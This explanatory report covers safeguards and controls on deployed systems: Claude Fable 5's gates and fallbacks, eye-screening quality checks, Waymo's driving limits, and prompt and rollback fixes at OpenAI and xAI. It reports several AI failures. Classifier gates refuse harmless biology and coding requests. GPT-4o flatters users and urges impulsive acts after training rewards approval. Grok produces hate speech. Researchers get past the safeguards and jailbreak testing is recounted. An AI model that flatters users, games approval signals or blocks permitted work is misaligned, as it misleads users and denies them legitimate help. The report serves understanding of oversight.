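| The API, with its usual settings | Nobody answers | The response gives a reason and a category |
| The API, with fallback switched on | A substitute model answers | The response records the switch |
| Some other Claude products | Opus answers, and the developer cannot turn this off | The software records an event |

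Developers who use the API can also write their own code to send a blocked request to another model. Those who set up no fallback get a refusal, which may explain some early complaints that Fable 5 "refused" harmless prompts.

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than no answer. Suppose Fable 5 would answer 900 of 1,000 harmless biology questions well, and Opus would answer 800 well. If the gate flags all 1,000, users lose 900 good answers if it refuses them, but only 100 if it sends them to Opus. The operator can therefore set a much lower threshold, and accept many more false positives, for the same loss of good answers.

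Someone with bad intentions also gets an answer from Opus, but they could have asked Opus directly, so the fallback only has to withhold what Fable 5 can do and Opus cannot. This works if Opus is safe enough on its own. Anthropic says all its recent leading models have a gate meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

A fallback is more disruptive in the middle of a long task. If a programming agent has worked for an hour on Fable 5 and one step triggers the gate, a weaker model has to continue from there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped partway.

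### Five per cent of sessions and 0.03% of traffic

Anthropic said at launch that its gates triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers every visible fallback, whether the request was harmful or not. A separate estimate of 0.03% of traffic applied only to a hidden safeguard against helping to develop advanced language models.

People soon mixed up what the figures measured. The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, applies the first figure to greetings alone. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gives the second as a share of developers.

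Sessions and traffic are also different units. If users hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 50 of those sessions contain one fallback each, then 5% of sessions have a fallback but only 0.25% of requests do (50 of 20,000). Neither of Anthropic's figures is a false positive rate, because neither separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Harmless questions that the gate caught

The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless requests. The Executive Brief names the research scientist Mike Famulare among those blocked on their first message. Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5 could not explain prions, misfolded proteins that cause disease, without handing the request to Opus.

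The gate did the same with a reporter's question about how cancer misinformation spreads and with a request to explain the types of cancer. The notice, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), warned that the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well". The gate probably affected teachers and students too, since Anthropic later listed learning about biology among the everyday uses it wanted to stop blocking.

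According to developers' reports in *False Positives*, the cybersecurity gate could fire when they asked Fable 5 to look for unused code, or when a file contained ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook". In the language Rust, for example, "unsafe" marks code that the usual automatic checks do not fully cover. Programming tools often send project files along with the user's message, which might explain how a greeting could set off a gate.

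*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the fallbacks also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because some of the answers came from the weaker model. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score from that test measures Opus's performance.

These reports show what kinds of request the gates caught but not how often. In many of the biology examples, the classifier was working as intended. Anthropic had set it to block nearly the whole subject, which included harmless questions about cancer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

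### The safeguard that users could not see

The system card, 319 pages long at launch, also described a safeguard that worked in secret. If Fable 5 received a request about building advanced language models, such as how to design the chips or the software that trains them across many computers, it would still answer, but less well. Ready quotes the three methods that Anthropic named:

| Method | How it can weaken an answer |
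|---|---|
| Prompt modification | Software changes the text that the model reads |
| Steering vectors | Software adds chosen numbers to the model's activations, which pushes its behaviour in one direction |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Developers train a small set of weights, usually extra ones, and leave the rest alone |

Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would hold back the companies most willing to break those terms.

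*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it hid the fallback. When a fallback is visible, people can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The gate then has to cover many wordings, which takes time to get right and catches more harmless requests. A hidden gate shows no notice, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release it sooner.

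That argument is coherent, but secrecy also removes the main way to find errors. Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its models, noted that a developer who gets bad advice cannot tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a restriction had taken effect. Developers who don't know they were restricted can't appeal if the restriction was a mistake. A weakened answer can also do more damage than a refusal, because the developer may act on it.

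Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret withdrawal of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared for academic research.

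Howard's objection is hard for Anthropic to answer, because making the safeguard visible doesn't address it. The complaint about secrecy was easier to fix. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests did, and by 11 June it had rewritten the system card. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

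In its statement, as given in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that a visible gate would need to flag more harmless requests to stay hard to evade. It also told users they could report mistakes through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for the API.

### A way round the gate, and a stricter classifier

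On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

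Anthropic replied that in its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic accepts such errors as part of what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the gate blocks on purpose. Suppose harmful requests normally score at least 0.7 and rewording can lower a score by 0.2. A harmful request could then score 0.5 and get past a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block that request, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

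The evidence that the gates resist attack is fairly good, though Anthropic reported most of it. Before the launch, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the gate will handle new ones.

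Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A gate offers no protection if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it. According to the Fable 5 system card, a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities.

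### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Total fallbacks, on all subjects, fell by much less on some products than on others. The difference probably reflects how many of each product's fallbacks had been about biology:

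*fall in all fallbacks* = *biology's share of fallbacks* × 0.85

Dividing each estimated fall by 0.85 gives a rough figure for that share:

| Product | Estimated fall in all fallbacks | Implied share about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the general chatbot | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, for developers | 7% | 8% |

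The last column assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product. Before the update, about 790 of every 1,000 fallbacks on Claude.ai were on biology. The update would leave about 120 of those and all 210 of the others, 330 in total. People ask a chatbot about symptoms and blood tests, which the biology gate can catch. Programmers mostly set off the cybersecurity gate, which this update did not change, so their fallbacks would fall by less.

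Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use it for much of their work. Anthropic defends this by saying that harmless and harmful research can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

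There is little evidence that the new classifier still catches harmful requests. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning work with both good and bad uses, but it gave no catch rate. The 85% drop in fallbacks isn't evidence of this either, because raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks. If 1,000 old fallbacks included ten dangerous requests, the 150 that remain might include all ten or only five. Cunningham and colleagues had published the number of vulnerabilities that testers found in an earlier gate, so Anthropic could have published a similar figure for this one.

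### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and access for vetted users

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, narrowed the cybersecurity gate. MacRumors (2026) reports that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same change as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users, which is a slightly different measure because an intervention can be correct. Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on biology. This is presumably the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

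One reason for the fall is that Anthropic changed what it wanted to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, as Opus 5 already could. But Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Anthropic widened the safety margin around the subjects that remained blocked. Its gates fire less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

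Anthropic had begun to lose business because of false positives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

A virologist's legitimate question may be word for word the one an attacker would ask, and even a better classifier could not tell them apart by their wording. Anthropic checks who is asking instead. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Access to Mythos is limited to members of these programs, and other users get Fable.

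Vetting moves the errors to the decision about whom to admit, where a careless check could let in an attacker and a strict one shuts out honest researchers. According to MacRumors, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to companies and individuals in the United States when it came out, so a vaccine laboratory elsewhere had to use the fallback model. Anthropic also offers narrower access through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This gives business customers some benefit from the stronger model without letting them send it any request they like.

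Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and says the company has expanded both verification programmes.

Customers without that access can plan around the gate. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the business file-storage company Box, advised sending security work directly to Opus instead of waiting for the gate to switch models mid-task. It also recommended measuring how often fallbacks occur, since a team that knows which of its work the gate affects can make a stronger case for access to Mythos.

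## Eye screening in Thai clinics: controlling the images a model receives

Claude Fable 5's gates block requests whose answers could be dangerous. Medical image models often have a check that blocks poor-quality pictures instead, because a model that reads a blurred photograph of an eye may give a wrong diagnosis. When Google tried an eye-screening model in Thai clinics, the check rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

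The model looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had about 4.5 million people with the condition and only 200 retinal specialists.

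### The clinics and their photographs

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses in 11 clinics worked with the model. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and the Google team visited them regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

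Before the clinics used the model, a nurse photographed the patient's retinas, made a first judgement and sent the photos to an eye doctor, usually elsewhere. Most nurses could tell that something was wrong but not how serious it was. They emailed normal-looking photos in batches covering several weeks, and the doctor typically replied one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photos by instant message, which usually brought an answer within days. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks.

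With the model, a nurse could in principle get a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. Some nurses also hoped to use the results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues).

The screening software returned no result for photographs below a set quality standard. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, and a blur or dark patch can hide the small signs of disease it detects. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the software rejected a picture, they sometimes took another or edited the one they had. An edited picture might pass the check, but editing cannot recover detail the camera didn't capture.

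Retakes also took longer than they should have, because the software ran on remote computers and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

### What a rejected photograph meant for the patient

At first, the study's rules required every patient with an unreadable photograph to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Patients could lose a day's pay or have to find someone with a car. Nurses were frustrated when they had checked the rejected photograph themselves and seen no sign of disease.

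These referrals could also have overwhelmed the specialists. Suppose Thailand met its target and screened 2.7 million people a year, and the software rejected one in five. That would create 540,000 extra appointments, or 2,700 for each of the 200 retinal specialists. Other eye doctors could take some of them, but the model was meant to reduce the specialists' work.

The share of patients affected may be higher than the share of photographs that fail. If each patient has one photograph per eye and 21% of photographs fail, the share of patients affected ranges from 21%, when both of a patient's photographs always fail together, to 42%, when no patient has more than one failure.

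During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the unreadable pictures alongside the patients' medical records and referred only those patients who seemed to need an examination. This defers the decision to a person before the model has scored anything. It spares some patients the trip, provided that a specialist can see more in the picture than the software can detect.

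### A quality test, better surroundings and written limits

Input control can combine a test that rejects unsuitable inputs, changes to the surroundings that make suitable inputs more likely, and written limits on which people and equipment the model is for. The Thai clinics had a strict test, but their lighting and workload made it hard to take images that passed.

IDx-DR, an American system for the same disease, uses all three. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it worked in ten primary care practices in 2017:

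| Measure | How IDx-DR applied it |
|---|---|
| Quality test | Separate software checks the focus, colour balance, exposure and area of the retina shown |
| Surroundings | Every practice uses the same model of camera, operators get four hours of training, and eye drops are available |
| Written limits | Only adults of 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |

The operator, an ordinary member of the practice's staff, follows a fixed procedure:

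1. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye.
2. Within seconds, the quality software accepts them or reports whether the fault lies in the picture quality or in the part of the eye shown.
3. If it rejects them, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the third attempt fails, the operator gives the patient drops that widen the pupils, waits up to 30 minutes and makes up to three more attempts.
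5. If those fail too, the system reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis.

The second step makes the test more useful than a refusal alone, because the operator learns what to correct. The drops help because they widen the pupil, which lets more light reach the retina and return to the camera. Darkening the room also widens the pupil, at no risk to the patient, though often by less.

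The written limits also cover what a negative result means. IDx-DR tests only for diabetic eye disease, so a practice that treated a negative result as a general all-clear would be using the system outside its limits. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result.

### From 90% on clear photographs to 82% of patients

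Google's team reported an accuracy of more than 90% for its model. An earlier Thai study of such a model, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 gradable photographs. Accuracy measured only on gradable photographs leaves out what happens to patients whose pictures fail the quality test.

Take 100 invented patients who have the disease. The software rejects the photographs of 21, and the clinic refers those patients to a specialist, but half never go. The model finds the disease in 90% of the other 79. The share of patients whose disease somebody finds is then

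*usable share* × *model's recall* + *rejected share* × *attendance*

which is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.816. So the model detects about 71 patients and a specialist examines 10 or 11 more, which makes about 82 in total. The model misses about eight, and the other 10 or 11 never have an examination. Nothing about the model has become worse, but the programme finds 82% of the disease, compared with 90% on clear photographs.

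The formula also shows what different remedies would achieve:

| Situation | Found by the model | Found by a specialist after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 71.1 | 10.5 | 81.6 |
| Better photographs: the software rejects only 4 patients | 86.4 | 2.0 | 88.4 |
| Every rejected patient attends | 71.1 | 21.0 | 92.1 |
| No quality test, and the model finds 60% of the disease in poor photographs | 83.7 | 0 | 83.7 |

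If every rejected patient attended, the total would be higher than the model's 90%, because the example assumes that specialists miss nothing. Rejection causes harm only when too few patients make the journey. In the last row, reading the poor photographs finds slightly more disease than rejecting them, because the model finds 60% of the cases in them and only 50% of rejected patients attend. But about eight of the 21 patients with poor photographs would be wrongly told that their eyes were healthy, and they might not come back for a year. Patients who get no result at least know that they could still have the disease. The model would probably also raise more false alarms on poor photographs.

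The example counts a patient as found once the model detects the disease, but the patient still has to reach a specialist for treatment. People may be more willing to travel after a positive result than after an unreadable picture. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) calls the idea that instant results improve attendance "implied but unproven", and points out that poorer countries may have no specialist with time to see the extra patients.

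### Accuracy and usable photographs in two trials

Google's fieldwork accompanied a study of the model's accuracy in clinics, probably the one later published as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine Thai primary care sites screened 7,651 eligible patients. The model gave its result immediately, and regional specialists checked every image as a precaution.

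For disease severe enough to threaten sight, the model had a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears, was about 95% for both. So the model worked about as well in real clinics as in the laboratory, at least for the patients in the study, which excluded those whose eyes the nurses could not photograph.

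The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That total includes referrals for disease, unreadable photographs and poor eyesight, so it is only an upper limit on the share of patients without a usable picture.

The IDx-DR trial separately reported how many patients got a result. Of 852 patients with a reliable diagnosis for comparison, 819 (96.1%) did. Only 64.7% of patients got a result from the first set of photographs. The others needed one to five more attempts, and 23.6% of patients needed pupil-dilating drops. Without retakes and drops, the system might have rejected about a third of patients.

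Among people who got a result, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for anything worse than mild retinopathy. That target is harder than the Thai one because it includes less advanced disease. IDx-DR detected 37 of 38 cases of sight-threatening disease, but 38 cases are too few for a useful comparison with Google's model.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff. They also compared the system with a stricter standard, based on expert photographers' pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Some of the drop therefore comes from disease outside the images the software received.

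The 33 patients without a result included ten with the disease. The system would have found 173 of the 208 cases (83%) if none of the ten saw a specialist, and 183 (88%) if all of them did. Attendance made a difference of only five points because retakes and drops had left so few patients without a result. In the Thai example, the difference is 21 points.

The company that makes IDx-DR, founded by Abràmoff, paid for the trial. A separate firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end, which makes the figures more trustworthy. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first medical AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor's review. According to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, the approval covered the software together with a camera from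 one manufacturer, Topcon, so the camera was part of the written limits.

### IDx-DR without retakes or eye drops

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, published in January 2026, shows how much of that 96.1% depended on the procedure. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues used the system on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. To imitate a busy practice with no eye doctor present, they darkened the room but gave no eye drops, and they did not allow retakes once they had sent the photographs to the software.

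Only 555 patients (63.4%) got a result. The software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set for the remaining 10.5%. In the American trial, a very similar 64.7% succeeded at the first attempt. The two groups of patients differed a lot, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that retakes and eye drops account for most of the gap between the two studies.

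Several things affected the chance of a usable picture:

| Factor | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Pupil size | Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result |
| Age | Patients with a result were 46 on average, and those with rejected photographs 61 |
| Cataract | The software rejected the photographs of 61% of patients with a cataract clouding the view of the right eye |
| Camera | Staff could not get a full set for 40% of the 47 patients photographed with a second make of camera |
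| Practice | A medical student's share of rejected photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to none on the fourth |

The student then stopped for 196 days during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the rejected share rose to 18.8% when they resumed. These are small numbers from one person, but they suggest that one training session may not be enough where staff change or screen patients only occasionally.

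In Karlsburg, the patients without a result were also more likely to be ill. Staff could not get a full set of photographs for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The example of 100 patients applied the overall rejection rate of 21% to people with the disease. If people with the disease are harder to photograph than healthy people, a programme will miss more disease than its overall rejection rate suggests.

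For the same reason, accuracy figures that leave out rejected patients can mislead. IDx-DR gave the same grade as a full eye examination for 54.2% of the patients with a result, but for only 34.2% of all those who had the examination. Among patients with a result, it overestimated the disease in 41.0%, which is the more cautious error, and underestimated it in 4.8%.

The study also casts doubt on how much the Thai researchers' rule change would help elsewhere. The software rejected about 29% of the cases with photographs, and those in which eye doctors could read the rejected photographs made up only 5.1% of all cases with photographs. Most of the rejected photographs in Karlsburg were unreadable to the doctors too, so sending them to a specialist would have spared few patients an examination.

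Drops would have produced more usable pictures but carry a small risk of a sudden, painful rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people. A clinic with no eye doctor has to weigh that risk against the disease it would otherwise miss. Some of the Karlsburg patients also fell outside the American limits, because the youngest was eight and about a hundred had already had laser treatment on a retina. The results are therefore a weaker guide to how IDx-DR would perform in the practices it was designed for.

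### The programmes in 2026

Both systems are still in use. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, March 2026) reports that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than a million screenings with the model, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. It does not give the share of photographs that the software rejected or the share of referred patients who saw a specialist, the two figures that matter most in the example above. Thailand's health ministry has registered a trial, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, to compare AI screening with screening by health workers.

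*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports a randomised trial in which autonomous AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. Patients tested during an ordinary appointment do not need a separate trip, which many would miss. But young people are the easiest to photograph because they usually have wide pupils and clear lenses, so older patients may not do as well.

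### Keeping driverless cars off certain roads

Operators of driverless cars also use written limits. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it may drive itself. If the car handles one of those conditions badly, the operator can remove that condition from the domain while engineers work on the software.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water but only slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles,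 and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

A nurse can discard a bad photograph and take another, but a car that has reached floodwater still has to respond to it. Waymo therefore had to use weather information and maps to keep its cars away in advance. This approach will keep cars off some roads that stay dry, and it won't keep them off a road flooded by a burst water main.

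Operators also have to decide when to lift a limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, after cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps, and again in May, after seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. On 16 June it began installing new software meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other hazards. It started to return to freeways on 25 June.

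The update did not solve the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one case, three cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets. Passengers could no longer take any freeway trips, including the great majority that would have met no roadworks. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the faults.

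## GPT-4o's flattery: editing the system prompt and restoring the old model

Waymo kept its cars off roads they handled badly while its engineers worked on new software. When an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI could also restore the previous version of the model, which it still had.

The update made GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company first edited the system prompt and then restored the old model:

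| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and began watching how people used it |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | Edited the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users, with paying users due later that day |

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, but the company took longer to decide to act. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said the new version "glazes too much", slang for "flatters too much".

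### What the tests showed and what the testers felt

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

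Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

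The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured approval, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had also added those clicks to the signals that scored the model's answers in training, so flattery could raise the model's scores in both training and the test.

OpenAI suspects that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose training combined two scores:

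*total* = (1 − *w*) × *main score* + *w* × *user approval*

An honest answer gets a main score of 0.9 and an approval score of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.95. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.67. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements look good.

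### Why the prompt edit was fast and uncertain

A system prompt is text, so an operator can edit it without training a model or loading new weights onto thousands of computers. New conversations then start with the edited prompt.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's system prompt that another user had obtained. The old version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the flattery. The company later said that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

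No code forces a model to obey its system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn to prioritize these instructions during training, so they can fail to follow them. OpenAI's new line therefore had to counteract the flattery that the update had just trained into the same weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar point at the time, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but published no figures on how well it worked.

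### What the rollback gave up

Restoring the old weights was more certain to work, because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved with hundreds of millions of users. But the rollback also removed the update's other intended improvements, which were to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, its knowledge of recent events and its skills in science and mathematics. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately before combining them, but it would have had to train another version to keep only the good ones.

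Restoring the old model did not fully fix the sycophancy either. After the rollback, OpenAI still planned to change its training methods and system prompts to reduce it.

The two fixes also reached different users. One of OpenAI's API options always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Developers who used it wrote their own system prompts, so the edit to ChatGPT's prompt presumably didn't affect them.

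### Grok: a prompt that caused the failure

Changing a prompt can cause harm as quickly as it can reduce it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that runs Grok on X. Grok soon began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and switched off Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

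xAI explained that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. To find the harmful ones, its engineers used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same spirit.

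xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt. This could be a more complete repair than OpenAI's edit, because on xAI's account the fault was in the text and not in the weights.

xAI's account may be incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's prompt the same Monday, adding instructions to assume media bias and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that Grok could support. The three lines in xAI's account are worded differently, and xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each instruction contributed.

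Within days xAI had to edit the prompt of its newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying it had "tweaked the prompts". According to BusinessGhana, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect and added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis". Removing the original lines had stopped the first failure, but Grok 4 could still find web pages about it.

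### The goblin line in Codex

In April 2026 people noticed that OpenAI had added a line to Codex's prompt to suppress talk of goblins. The line barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (Willison, 2026).

The list follows OpenAI's investigation of the habit, which found that the model also often mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate, but the instruction covers all animals, so it could discourage a harmless comparison with a frog. OpenAI didn't report how often the model mentioned creatures with and without the instruction.

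Rolling back would have been a poor choice here because it would have meant giving up a new model over a verbal habit that the previous model also had, to a lesser degree.

### How many instructions a model can follow

IFScale was the first widely cited test of long lists of instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used it to test 20 models, asking each to write a business report containing up to 500 particular words. At 500, the best model included only 68% of them. According to the summary in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 words to include, models missed words later in the list noticeably more often.

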